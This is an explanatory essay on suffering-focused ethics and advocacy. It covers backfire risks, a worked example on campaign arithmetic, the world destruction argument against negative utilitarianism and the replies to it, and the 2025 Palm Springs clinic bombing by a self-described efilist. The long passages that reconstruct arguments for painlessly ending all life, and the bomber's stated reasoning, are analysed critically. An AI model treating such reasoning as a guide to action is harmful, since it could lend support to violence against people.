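# Backfire and reputational risks of suffering-focused moral advocacy

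## What is suffering-focused advocacy, and how can it backfire?

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that give priority to preventing suffering, especially severe suffering, over creating happiness. Suffering-focused advocacy tries to win people over to these views, or to concern for particular victims, such as people in untreated pain, animals on farms and in the wild, and, more speculatively, computer systems that might have experiences. Advocates write essays and journal articles, give lectures, run campaigns and look for others who already share their concern. Their work backfires when it undermines their aim, for instance when a campaign leaves fewer people willing to prevent suffering than before.

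### Strong and weak forms

Simon Knutsson and Magnus Vinding, who both defend suffering-focused views, treat being suffering-focused as a matter of degree. These views differ in how much weight suffering gets and in what else matters.

The most discussed suffering-focused view is negative utilitarianism, the idea that we should minimise total suffering. Its strong form gives happiness no weight, while weak forms give it less weight than suffering. Classical utilitarianism is the view that we should maximise happiness minus suffering, giving the two equal weight.

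Let H stand for the happiness in an outcome and S for the suffering, in the same units. Classical utilitarians rank outcomes by H − S. Weak negative utilitarians rank them by H − kS, where k is some number greater than one, and strong negative utilitarians rank them by −S alone. Now compare a world with 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering to an empty world, which scores zero under all three views. The classical score is 80. With k at 3 the score is 40, so the world is still better than the empty one, but with k at 10 it is −100. The strong score is −20, and adding happiness would not change it. Some views have no exchange rate between happiness and the worst suffering. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* describes views on which certain forms of suffering have "lexical" priority, so that an act that adds to such suffering is always worse than one that does not,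 whatever its other effects.

Critics have mostly targeted strong negative utilitarianism. Knutsson and Vinding discuss a case from the philosopher Thomas Hurka in which one can create either nothing or a world of billions of ecstatic people, one of whom has a brief toothache. Strong negative utilitarianism favours creating nothing, which Hurka finds absurd. A related but harsher objection, the world destruction argument, is that negative utilitarianism would make it a duty to kill everyone painlessly if one could.

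Many suffering-focused views are not utilitarian, though. Some combine a duty to reduce suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. Others apply the priority on reducing suffering only to politics, not to private life. In 1979 the Swedish philosopher Ragnar Ohlsson proposed an absolute prohibition on benefiting people whose lives are already acceptable if doing so causes someone else's death, unbearable suffering or degradation. Knutsson and Vinding also count main strands of Buddhist ethics as suffering-focused, including the thought of the eighth-century philosopher Shantideva. This range of views makes advocacy harder, because an audience may assume that a speaker with a mild view holds the starkest one.

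### S-risks and the organisations that work on them

Much suffering-focused work concerns the far future, particularly s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) gives the standard definition, which covers events that bring about "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering, where "significant" means large relative to the future suffering that people can expect and can still affect. DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by cause. Suffering might be a by-product of a large project, such as a future economy running vast computations that happen to contain minds in pain. Someone with great power might cause it out of cruelty or revenge. Or it might arise without any agent, as wild animal suffering does on Earth.

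An s-risk differs from an extinction risk. In an example from the 2016 paper, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Humanity has neither died out nor lost its potential, and there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, but the event still counts as an s-risk because of the absolute amount of suffering. People can also worry about s-risks without accepting future pessimism, the belief that the long-term future will probably contain more bad than good. The same paper puts the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering above one, perhaps well above, if one weighs the two equally. The worst outcomes could still deserve attention first, because few people work on preventing them.

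These priorities can conflict, however. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, weighs suffering, extinction and the loss of positive value together, partly because measures against one danger may increase another. Preventing extinction makes a long future more likely, including a bad one. An advocate who explains this carelessly in public could seem to favor extinction.

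The histories of the main organisations overlap. The Effective Altruism Foundation began by coordinating effective altruism in the German-speaking countries. Members of this movement try to do the most good with the resources they have. The foundation's research project, the Foundational Research Institute, dates from July 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. The foundation renamed the project the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020 (*EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)*). The center became an independent British charity at the end of 2021 and now concentrates on worst-case risks from advanced AI. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering in 2020 to develop suffering-focused ethics and study how to prevent s-risks. Jonathan Leighton founded the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering in Switzerland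 in 2016. It campaigns against factory farming and for pain relief, such as morphine for terminal cancer patients in poorer countries.

These groups do different kinds of advocacy. The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS) openly asks society to make preventing intense suffering its highest ethical priority. The Center for Reducing Suffering aims at a smaller audience, and it describes building a field around suffering-focused ethics as part of its mission in its *Essay contest* announcement. The Center on Long-Term Risk does mostly technical and conceptual research, though it also builds a community of people who share its concerns.

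### The case for advocacy

Moral advocacy, or values spreading, is activity meant to change people's values. In his 2017 essay *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann distinguishes it from "blunt repetition" of one's convictions and says it works best alongside good research that shows what the values mean in practice. The values he has in mind include a larger moral circle (the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes into account), suffering-focused views on population ethics, and the idea that s-risks deserve attention.

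The essayist Brian Tomasik, whom Baumann names beside the philosopher Peter Singer as someone whose advocacy inspired many others, argues that promoting suffering-focused values is more robust than campaigning for a particular policy, because the policy's effects may differ from what campaigners expect. For example, someone might campaign against climate change to reduce suffering, only to learn that a warmer world would have contained less suffering among wild animals. The campaign would then have been counterproductive. If they had instead spread the principle that extreme suffering comes first, the people they persuaded could change course when the evidence changed. Future generations will understand their own problems better than anyone does today, so on this argument it is safer to pass on a concern for suffering than support for a specific policy. Tomasik adds that one more climate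 campaigner makes little difference because there are already many, whereas very few people promote suffering-focused ethics.

The argument is good as far as it goes, but the same flexibility means advocates cannot control which projects adherents choose. The principle is therefore only as safe as the judgement of the people who apply it. Tomasik acknowledges this, listing among the downsides the chance that someone unstable takes the idea as a licence for destruction.

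Baumann's main argument is that advocates need not convert society. A small minority may achieve much of the benefit, because the easiest ways of reducing suffering come first. For example, most people care rather little about farmed animals, yet many societies have passed basic welfare laws and require workers to stun animals before slaughter. In his view, these measures prevent a large share of these animals' suffering. If concern for suffering has diminishing returns of this kind, a modest amount "might go a long way" in the future too. But the concern must be consistent, he adds, and covering dogs while leaving out pigs, wild animals and possible digital minds is not enough.

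The example is less encouraging given how many more animals are now killed. DiGiovanni cites global figures showing that the number of land animals killed for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. Modest concern may have made the treatment of each animal less harsh, but it did not stop this roughly sevenfold growth. Baumann concedes that factory farming remains horrific, so his claim is best read as being about the first steps.

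He also sets out what has to be true for advocacy to reduce suffering at all:

- Advocating a value system increases the number of people who hold it.
- Better values lead, on average, to better actions.
- Human values have a real influence on the future.

The consequences depend on which of these assumptions fails. If human values don't shape the future, for example because competition or uncontrolled AI determines it, advocacy is futile and wastes the advocate's time and money. If advocacy reduces the number of adherents, or if adherents act badly, it does harm. Baumann offers a possible counterexample to the claim about actions, which is that many supporters of animal rights also support preserving wilderness, where animals suffer in great numbers.

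His example of advocacy that strengthens its opponents is the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation notorious for its campaign against gay people. He suggests that its advocacy may have pushed opinion the other way by producing more gay rights activists or a public backlash. He gives no data for this example, which illustrates a more general worry that values behave like an ecosystem, in which every push provokes a push back.

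Baumann thought in 2017 that compassionate values would mostly avoid this outcome. He saw no movement against effective altruism or antispeciesism, the view that a being's species is no reason to discount its interests. Many people disagreed with these ideas, but disagreeing with an idea is not the same as fighting for its opposite. His judgment assumed that advocates would work in a smart way, and he accepted that they could do damage otherwise.

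This claim needs testing, as his evidence for it was thin. An idea may have no opponents because it is inoffensive, or equally because hardly anyone has heard of it, in which case success would remove the protection of obscurity. His list also mixes uncontroversial ideas with contentious ones. Kindness to animals offends few people, but the claim that no amount of happiness makes up for extreme suffering contradicts what many people believe about their own lives and their children's.

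### Four routes to backfire

An idea's reputation can suffer without organised opposition. When listeners associate the idea with something repellent, they stop listening, and the association also hurts later speakers, who may hold much milder views. Knutsson and Vinding suggest that the charge critics bring most often may be that such views favour ending the world or wiping out everybody in it, and they complain that critics direct it at more views than it fits. That reply matters in academic discussion, but it does less to protect a reputation, because a mistaken association puts people off as effectively as a correct one.

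Suffering-focused views are easily confused with three others, and a newcomer who meets them all on the same web page is unlikely to tell them apart. Antinatalism is the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Efilism, an online offshoot of antinatalism, holds that all sentient life should end. Pro-mortalism is the view that it is better for those who exist to die sooner. Someone can give priority to preventing suffering and reject all three. As Knutsson and Vinding point out, even someone who cares only about minimising suffering has a reason to stay alive if their life spares others enough of it, and people who count frustrated preferences as a harm can regard death as bad for the person who dies.

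Advocacy can mobilise opposition by prompting people who had no particular view to work against the advocate. In DiGiovanni's example, some people lobby governments against space exploration to prevent s-risks, others lobby for it because they want an advanced civilisation across the galaxy, and the two efforts cancel out, wasting both sides' resources. People disagree about how far spreading values is a zero-sum contest of this kind. Baumann argues that the difference an advocate makes may grow over time as new activists recruit others, and the same holds for opponents. Calls for AI rights, meaning legal or moral protections that AI systems would hold for their own sake, might set off such a contest if they come too early or become tied to one political party.

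Even if an essay makes most of its readers a little kinder, one reader may adopt its ideas and plan violence. The violence would harm its victims first, but Tomasik argues that it would also harm the cause, since violence by a group with little power usually hurts that group's goals. He gives an example from a cause he abhors, noting that Dylann Roof's racist murders in South Carolina in 2015 led to the removal of the Confederate flag from the state's Capitol. The content of a message may affect this danger. DiGiovanni warns that if people associate suffering-focused views with pure consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, some may try to reduce as much suffering as they think they can, based on a faulty picture of the world.

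The last route is the hardest to notice because people accept the message and the campaign looks successful by its own measures, such as members, signatures or opinion polls, but suffering rises anyway. A society that has learned to value digital minds (computer systems that have, or might have, experiences of their own) might create them in enormous numbers because it thinks their lives are worth having, and some of those lives could be miserable. DiGiovanni raises this objection to moral circle expansion in general, since a civilisation that values other kinds of beings may spread them through space.

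### A worked example

Advocates can easily overlook the effect of backfire because they tend to count the people they persuade and have no easy way to count the people they alienate. The numbers below are invented and only show how the effects combine.

Suppose a campaign reaches 10,000 people, persuades 200 of them, and turns 50 others into opponents. An opponent who campaigns can do more than a supporter who merely agrees, so assume that each opponent offsets three supporters. The 50 opponents then cancel 150 converts, for a net gain of 50. The campaign also leaves a stigma, so the advocates' second campaign of the same size persuades only 150 people and again creates 50 opponents, for a net gain of zero.

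| | First campaign | Second campaign | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Converts | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| New opponents | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Supporters offset | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Net gain | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Without any backfire, two campaigns would have brought 400 supporters, but they brought a net 50. Opposition accounts for 300 of the missing 350, and stigma for the other 50. An organisation that counted only converts would report 350 and might well plan a third campaign.

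The result depends heavily on how many supporters each opponent offsets, which is the hardest number to measure. If C is the number of converts, O the number of opponents and r the number of supporters each opponent offsets, the net gain is C − rO. The two campaigns together gain 250 supporters if r is 1 and 50 if r is 3, but lose 50 if r is 4. Stigma also lowers the value of r at which a campaign breaks even, from 4 in the first campaign to 3 in the second.

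This sum counts every convert as a unit of good, which the other two routes give reason to doubt. If 40 of the first campaign's 200 converts act on their new values in ways that do as much harm as an ordinary supporter does good, they offset 40 of the other 160, leaving 120. Subtracting the 150 cancelled by opponents puts the campaign at −30. If a violent act in the idea's name would set the cause back by the equivalent of 10,000 supporters, and each campaign has a 1 in 200 chance of inspiring one, the expected loss is 50 supporters per campaign. That equals the net gain in the first column of the table, even though the organisers would see nothing wrong in 199 campaigns out of 200.

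## Does negative utilitarianism imply that the world should be destroyed?

The charge that suffering-focused views support killing everyone goes back, in English, to R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page note in the journal *Mind*. Karl Popper had suggested in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that ethics becomes clearer if people demand the elimination of suffering rather than the promotion of happiness. Smart replied with a thought experiment and gave the view its name.

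### Smart's ruler

Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Set out in steps, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. An act is right if no other available act would lead to less suffering.
2. If people go on living, they will suffer at least a little before they die naturally.
3. The weapon would prevent that suffering and cause none.
4. The ruler therefore has a duty to use the weapon.
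5. But using it would be wicked.
6. So the principle in step 1 is false.

Step 1 combines two claims that a person can hold separately. The first is act consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends only on how its results compare with those of the alternatives. Someone who believes in a right not to be killed, whatever the results, rejects this but can still give priority to suffering. The second claim is that happiness has no weight. Smart noted that an ordinary utilitarian can object to the weapon by pointing to the enjoyment it would cut short.

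The formula H − kS, happiness minus weighted suffering, shows how much depends on the second claim. It favours ending a world whenever kS is greater than H. In the earlier example of 100 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, this happens when k exceeds 5. Strong negative utilitarianism favours ending any world that contains suffering, including one with a million units of happiness and one of suffering. Even classical utilitarianism, where k is 1, favours ending a world in which suffering exceeds happiness.

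Step 3 assumes certain success. Smart admitted that the example was fanciful, though "unfortunately much less so" than it would have seemed in earlier times. Step 3 also covers only humans. Smart called his ruler a saviour of the animals too, but did not explain how the end of humanity would relieve the suffering of wild animals.

His second set of cases does not require such a weapon. If happiness counts for nothing, he argued, painless killing benefits the victim. The grief of relatives counts against it, but mourning out of sympathy for the dead person, who has escaped further suffering, would be irrational. Unregulated murder might cause chaos, but the state could license killings. Even a somewhat painful killing could be justifiable, because the illness and toothache most people would otherwise suffer outweigh the pain of a brief stab.

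Besides reducing suffering, Popper had two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny. A ruler who kills everyone would seem to violate both. Smart replied that these principles matter largely because of their consequences. He argued that even benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but that this would not happen if no one were left to suffer.

Popper probably never held the view that Smart attacked. Toby Ord reports that Popper agreed that Smart's conclusion follows if the principle is used as a test of right action, but said he had never meant it that way. Ord thinks Popper intended it as a rule of thumb for public policy. Magnus Vinding disputes this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, pointing to passages where Popper calls the fight against suffering a duty. Both agree, however,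 that Popper was not a utilitarian, so Smart's argument was a good reply to a theory Popper didn't hold.

### Ord's version

The argument reached the effective altruism movement through *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, an essay Ord put on his website in 2013. He addressed it to friends and acquaintances in the movement who, to his surprise, were negative utilitarians. He wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", because the suffering involved would be small compared with the suffering of everyday life.

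This drops Smart's condition that the killing be painless, and it makes the adherent look more dangerous. Someone who would press an imaginary painless button seems odd, but someone who would accept violence seems like a person to report to the police. Simon Knutsson has observed that the case against negative utilitarianism relied heavily on phrases of this kind, because they portray its adherents as fanatics and not merely as people with a mistaken theory of value.

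Ord also argued that the problem extends to individual deaths. Many negative utilitarians think that an average human life contains more bad than good. If so, he wrote, the death of one's own mother is an enormous benefit, roughly as good as removing all suffering from the rest of her life. An adherent can reply that grief and other side effects outweigh the benefit. Ord found that hard to believe, and added that even if it were true, murder would still be great for the victim and bad overall only because other people react so badly to it.

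The world-destruction objection is strong against views on which only suffering matters. It is weaker against people who also count thwarted wishes or a shortened life as harms, as many suffering-focused writers do. Ord distinguished four types of negative utilitarianism, from strong to weak, and objected to each separately. His remark about world destruction concerned the "hardline" adherent, but readers may remember the remark without that qualification. Knutsson (2016) complained in a reply that Ord's essay made strong claims without adequate caveats and without pointing readers to publications that challenge them.

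### The replacement parallel

Three years later, Knutsson published a fuller answer in the journal *Inquiry*, in a paper called *The world destruction argument* (2019), whose title others tried to have changed. He argued that classical utilitarianism has a similar implication, without denying that negative utilitarianism implies in theory that the world should be destroyed. If someone could painlessly kill everybody and replace them with happier beings, so that total happiness minus suffering was higher, then according to classical utilitarianism it would be right to do so. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described this replacement argument in 1984 as a reason many philosophers reject classical utilitarianism. According to Knutsson, academic authors have barely mentioned it since, while they continue to cite the parallel argument against negative utilitarianism.

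The parallel between negative and classical utilitarianism extends to good worlds. Negative utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a world that is a paradise apart from some mild, brief suffering. Classical utilitarianism implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a paradise without suffering if someone could replace them with beings whose total well-being would be slightly higher.

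Invented numbers make the structure plain. The replacement world below has more happiness than the present one and also more suffering.

| | Present world continues | All life ends | Everyone is killed and replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness (H) | 100 | 0 | 130 |
| Suffering (S) | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Classical score, H − S | 80 | 0 | **90** |
| Weak negative score, H − 3S | **40** | 0 | 10 |
| Strong negative score, −S | −20 | **0** | −40 |

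Both theories that Knutsson compares rank a mass killing first, but they choose different ones. Classical utilitarianism favours replacing the present world, which strong negative utilitarianism ranks last because it doubles the suffering. Weak negative utilitarianism favours keeping the present world with these numbers, but it would also favour replacement if the new world contained only 22 units of suffering, giving that world a score of 64 on the weak view.

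Knutsson thinks the classical utilitarian implication is more objectionable than the negative utilitarian one. He notes that people accept some killing to prevent worse things, such as putting down an injured animal, a police officer shooting an attacker, or fighting a war to stop further violence. Killing to create extra happiness has no such precedent. The comparison is fair about motive, but it leaves out who dies. Killing the injured animal ends its own suffering, and the attacker is the threat. If the world were destroyed, most of those killed would have wanted to live and would have threatened no one.

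Knutsson concludes only that the argument gives no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism, and that critics who favour the classical view must find another objection or explain why their own theory fares better. He expects the same to hold for similar theories, such as prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Both forms of utilitarianism could still be false, and someone who thinks killing everyone is wrong however good the results can accept every step of the paper and reject both.

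This limits how much the parallel can help an advocate's reputation. It helps in a debate with a classical utilitarian, or with someone like Ord, who describes himself as very sympathetic to utilitarianism. But most audiences are not choosing between two kinds of utilitarianism, and a listener who worries that a speaker's ethics would permit killing everyone will take little comfort from hearing that another theory would too.

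### Is the parity real?

A classical utilitarian might answer that the two implications differ in scope. Negative utilitarianism favours destruction wherever any suffering remains and someone has the means to end it. Classical utilitarianism favours it only if the replacement would be better or the future would be bad on balance. Knutsson considers the reply that classical utilitarianism therefore recommends killing in fewer situations, and objects that nobody has said how to count situations. He adds that in some cases only the classical theory favours killing. The example in the table becomes such a case if the only options are to leave the present world alone or to replace everyone.

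The objection to counting is sound, but classical utilitarians still gain reasons to protect people's lives as those lives get better, while strong negative utilitarians gain none. Knutsson responds by denying that positive well-being exists. He reports that even at the high points of his life he has felt mainly relief, and nothing he would call above neutral. People who remember joy differently will not be persuaded, and he concedes that the disagreement comes down to fundamental judgements and that he is unsure what more can be said about them.

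The philosopher Johan Gustafsson took a different approach in a 2022 draft, *Against Negative Utilitarianism*. He granted that an objection does little to help compare negative and classical utilitarianism if a similar one applies to the classical theory, so he looked for an objection with no such counterpart. His main example compares two outcomes in which the same people live for the same length of time. In the first, everyone enjoys a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person endures a century of torture and everyone else has a century without pleasure or pain. If pinpricks add up, then in a large enough population they are worse in total than the torture, and negative utilitarianism favours the second outcome. Yet the first seems better for every person and more equal, and it contains no torture.

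This example involves no killing, so it is an objection to the theory that leaves Knutsson's thesis about killing intact. The same is true of Ord's main objection. Suppose everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 of happiness. Any view that counts suffering more than twice as much as happiness implies that the trade is wrong, even though it is good for all of them.

Vinding answered Gustafsson in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*. He first argues that the example does not apply to views on which no number of pinpricks adds up to torture. He then constructs similar examples for classical utilitarianism. In one, the choice is between a neutral century for everyone and an outcome in which one person is tortured for a century while each of the others gets 50 years of intense suffering, 50 years of equally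 intense pleasure and one tiny extra pleasure. With enough people, the tiny pleasures outweigh the century of torture under classical utilitarianism.

Gustafsson anticipated a milder example of this kind, with tiny pains and pleasures in place of the intense ones. He replied that most people would accept the trade if the pleasures really matched the pains in intensity, and that those who wouldn't are imagining pleasures that are too weak. Vinding rightly objects that this assumes the classical exchange rate, which is the point in dispute. That leaves the two sides roughly even on simple additive versions of both theories. But avoiding Gustafsson's first example requires denying that small pains add up without limit, and he has another example against views that deny this. In it, the choice is between a century of bliss for everyone, with one barely severe pain for one person, and a century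 of almost severe pain for everyone. Vinding replies that defenders can either accept a sharp threshold or hold that suffering changes gradually from mild to extreme without one.

### Why suffering-focused writers reject destructive acts

These arguments concern hypothetical cases. Smart's ruler, for example, cannot fail, knows everything relevant and has only two options. In his critique of Ord, Vinding follows the writer Teo Ajantaival in separating what a view implies in such a case from what it implies for real people. He notes that several proponents deny, for various reasons, that there is any duty to destroy the world in practice.

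One reason a negative utilitarian might reject trying to destroy the world is that the attempt could fail and increase suffering. Suppose that the future holds 100 units of suffering if things go on as they are, that a failed attempt would raise this to 120 through war and repression, and that one attempt in ten succeeds and leaves none. The expected suffering after an attempt is 0.9 × 120, or 108, which is worse than doing nothing. The attempt should also be compared with peaceful work against suffering. If that work would reduce the total to 95, an attempt would have to bring expected suffering below 95 to be the better option.

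A successful attempt could also have bad consequences, and Knutsson lists several. If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals that suffer, and no humans left who might one day help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, beings that suffer could evolve again, and a later civilisation might spread through space and cause more suffering than ours would. If advanced AI caused the extinction, vastly more sentient beings could also replace humans. Knutsson lists points on the other side as well, chiefly that humans could not spread suffering to other planets if they were extinct, and he does not claim to have settled which side is stronger.

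Negative utilitarians also have strong tactical reasons to respect what most people care about, including staying alive, because people with unusual values achieve more by compromising with others than by fighting them. Knutsson adds a version of this argument from decision theory. A very large universe may contain many agents who reason much as we do, so if I decide to override everyone else's values, that is some evidence that agents like me elsewhere will override mine. This version depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and it applies equally to classical and negative utilitarians.

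Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral view is right, and taking several into account when deciding how to act. Anyone who gives some credence to rights, or to the value of happiness, has to consider that killing everyone might be the worst possible crime. If it were, nobody would be left to discover or correct the mistake.

Finally, many suffering-focused views include limits on killing. Vinding stresses that people can believe, and often have believed, that suffering matters more than happiness while also holding other values that forbid any attempt to destroy the world. They would reject such an attempt regardless of its expected results.

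### Are these reasons principled or contingent?

The first three reasons depend on facts that could have been otherwise. If an attempt to destroy the world were likely enough to succeed, no life would remain afterward, and there were nobody left to cooperate with, negative utilitarianism would favor the attempt, as in Smart's example. Someone who relies only on these reasons agrees with Smart about what the theory implies and disagrees about whether the situation will ever arise.

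Some utilitarians try to make contingent reasons against killing firmer by arguing that a good utilitarian doesn't calculate case by case but develops dispositions, such as a deep aversion to killing, that lead to better results over a lifetime. Knutsson doubts that this rescues either theory. The standard of right action remains the same, so a killing with the best results would still be right even if a well-trained person could never bring herself to do it. The best dispositions might also differ from person to person, and a head of state might do better to be prepared for exceptions. And if people should calculate only on rare occasions with enormous stakes, deciding whether to destroy the world looks like one of them.

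Moral uncertainty would be a reason not to destroy the world even for the ruler in Smart's example, who knows all the facts about the weapon but not which moral theory is true. It would not restrain someone who is certain that negative utilitarianism is true.

Limits on killing are the only fully principled item on the list, and those who accept them are no longer utilitarians, negative or otherwise. A critic may also question whether the limits would last, since somebody who thinks life contains nothing positive could reinterpret "do no harm" so that a painless death is no harm. That objection works against people who accept the limits only as a means to less suffering, but not against those who think that killing someone against their will wrongs them, whatever their life contains.

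Contingent reasons can still be strong. Classical utilitarians also appeal to likely consequences when critics ask why a surgeon shouldn't kill one patient to save five with the organs, and few people suspect them of planning to do it. Together, the practical reasons against destroying the world are more than enough to decide what to do, since nobody is in the position of Smart's ruler. They are less satisfactory for reassuring an audience, because listeners want to know whether the speaker thinks destroying the world would be wrong, and explaining that it would probably not work doesn't tell them.

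### Häyry's revision

Some philosophers have therefore tried to change the theory. Fricke (2002), in *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus*, found no satisfactory version based on pain and pleasure, but thought that two versions based on preferences deserved further study. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, went further and replaced suffering with the frustration of two fundamental needs, the need not to suffer and the need not to have one's autonomy "dwarfed", that is, to run one's life by one's own will. He counts frustrating the second need as no less bad than frustrating the first, and gives no moral weight to happiness.

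His method is a series of questions about anything that frustrates a fundamental need:

- Does the affected party accept the frustration? If so, nobody has a duty to prevent it.
- If not, can the party prevent it without help? Then it would be prudent to do so, but others have no duty.
- If the party needs help, others have a provisional duty to give it.
- Would helping frustrate someone else's fundamental needs? Then the theory gives no verdict, and people must settle the case by a wider ethical inquiry.

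Häyry applies this to what he calls the Big Red Button, which would make humankind vanish instantly. He argues that continued existence frustrates people's needs, but humanity can accept that, so nobody has a duty to press the button. In his view, dissenters may end their own lives but not the lives of those who want to go on. He also rejects killing all sentient life, because animals' instincts are mostly geared to survival, which he takes as a possible form of self-direction.

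Adding autonomy to the list of values does not by itself rule out pressing the button. Häyry holds that frustration, including the frustration of autonomy, accumulates the longer humanity exists. Pressing the button would override the will of everyone now alive once but prevent all later frustration, so the total could still be smallest with everyone dead. Häyry blocks this conclusion by refusing to trade one party's needs against another's. He acknowledges that his deferral clause is a side constraint that goes against always minimising what is bad, and so concedes that the minimising caused the problem.

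It is also unclear whether humanity can accept suffering as a single agent. A child with a painful illness has not agreed to suffer, and the people who will suffer in 200 years can't be asked. In hard cases the theory relies on other moral considerations, so it does not by itself forbid killing in every such case.

Häyry's revision partly solves the reputational problem that suffering-focused ethics seems hostile to human life. He compared his view with liberal opinion on nine contested matters, and found that negative utilitarianism based on suffering alone conflicts with liberal opinion on six, including the right to live. His own view leaves three points of contention: voluntary human extinction, the right to have children and the duty not to have them. He says he would not press the button and does not recommend it to anyone. But he also confirms part of the worry by saying that humankind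 would be wise to choose extinction if everyone agreed, and that people have a strong provisional duty not to reproduce.

### Should negative utilitarians keep quiet?

Karim Akerma, an independent scholar who writes on antinatalism, published a comment on the article in the same journal. *On Matti Häyry's "Exit Duty Generator"* begins by arguing that people could be distressed to learn that others seriously defend negative utilitarianism. By the theory's own standard, its adherents might then do better to stop advocating it. Akerma presents Häyry's reform as an alternative to giving up the theory, since a version that respects autonomy might cause less anxiety.

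Philosophers call a theory self-effacing when following it would lead people not to believe or promote it. Such a theory could still be true, since talking about a correct view might do harm. Whether negative utilitarians should stay silent depends on how much distress their advocacy causes, whom it upsets, and how much suffering it prevents, and Akerma offers no evidence on any of these. Making a few readers anxious would matter little compared with securing pain relief for thousands of dying patients. But a campaign for pain relief does not need the theory, and OPIS can argue for morphine without raising the question of whether humanity should exist. The risk of distress is mainly a reason not to publicise the starkest form of the view, which is the most likely to upset people and has the least clear practical benefit.

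Akerma's comment illustrates the difficulty. He thinks the reform is unnecessary because suffering, properly understood, already includes the misery of losing control over one's life. That leaves the case where no one has time to feel anything. He argues that if a scientist annihilated the Earth in a millisecond, nobody would be worse off, because nobody would be left whose wishes had been violated. He accepts the "grotesquely counterintuitive" result that killing one person in a robbery is more reprehensible than abolishing the human race in an instant. He adds that he would not press the button, because he would fear that it might fail and could not overcome his drive for self-preservation.

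Both reasons depend on circumstances, and neither concerns the people who would die. As philosophy, this is candid and accepts what the theory implies, but readers who had heard the accusation only from critics could then quote it from a defender.

### Why the association persists

The argument has survived partly because it is useful in teaching. J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's brother, repeated it in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). In about a page he introduces negative utilitarianism, says that an adherent would arguably have to favour exterminating the human race, and mentions the "benevolent world exploder". He then recommends worrying about misery before happiness as a rule of thumb, because we can usually do more good that way and people agree more readily about evils than about goods. Readers meet the exploder before this modest and widely acceptable version of the idea. Ord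 writes that the theory's main role in academic philosophy is as a rival to classical utilitarianism that introductory classes mention, criticise severely and discard.

Students usually meet objections to classical utilitarianism through smaller cases, such as the surgeon who kills for organs or the sheriff who frames an innocent man to prevent a riot. Knutsson notes that philosophers have said much less about elimination as an objection to the theory. Negative utilitarianism, by contrast, is associated with the destruction of the world. He finds philosophers endorsing the world destruction argument as recently as 2015. The earliest version he cites is in Swedish, from 1955, by the philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against a view of his own.

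Outside universities, efilists accept the destruction of the world as a goal, though Smart offered it as a refutation of negative utilitarianism. His example may also discourage people in universities from defending milder or better versions of the view. Häyry had sketched all the elements of his theory in a 1994 book, but he explains in a footnote to the 2023 article that he did not commit himself to it then because of peer pressure.

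## How was the 2025 Palm Springs bombing linked to suffering-focused ideas?

On the morning of 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, a 25-year-old from Twentynine Palms, California, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, killing himself and injuring four other people. In writings he left behind, he endorsed efilism, called himself a pro-mortalist and used the label "negative utilitarian". Few people outside small online forums had heard of efilism before the attack. There were already fears that pessimistic writing might inspire violence, and this bomber described himself in terms used in suffering-focused ethics.

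### The attack and its stated motive

The clinic, American Reproductive Centers, offers in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and was closed for the weekend. It said that the blast hurt no staff and damaged no eggs or embryos, according to Michigan Public's *FBI says primary suspect in Calif. fertility clinic bombing likely died* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that all four injured people had left hospital by 21 May.

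Akil Davis, who led the FBI's Los Angeles office, called the bombing terrorism and said that Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations". An FBI spokesperson added that agents were examining evidence of antinatalist views. In June, prosecutors charged an alleged accomplice and attributed the attack to "pro-mortalism, anti-natalism, and anti-pro-life ideology" in a Justice Department press release, *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. They summarised this ideology as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. The release does not mention efilism or negative utilitarianism.

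The phrase "anti-pro-life" confused many people, because Americans use "pro-life" for opposition to abortion. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) pointed out that the clinic performs no abortions, and The Washington Times found that Bartkus never mentioned abortion. By "pro-lifers" he meant people who think life is worth continuing.

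In a half-hour recording, the bomber complained mainly that nobody had obtained his consent before bringing him into existence. A strong negative utilitarian couldn't use this argument about autonomy, because on that view a lack of consent matters only if it leads to suffering. On his website he relied more on suffering, arguing that dying sooner spares a person future suffering and, more importantly, spares other sentient beings the suffering that person would cause. This is a bad argument even by a negative utilitarian standard, because it leaves out the suffering people relieve and the grief a death causes.

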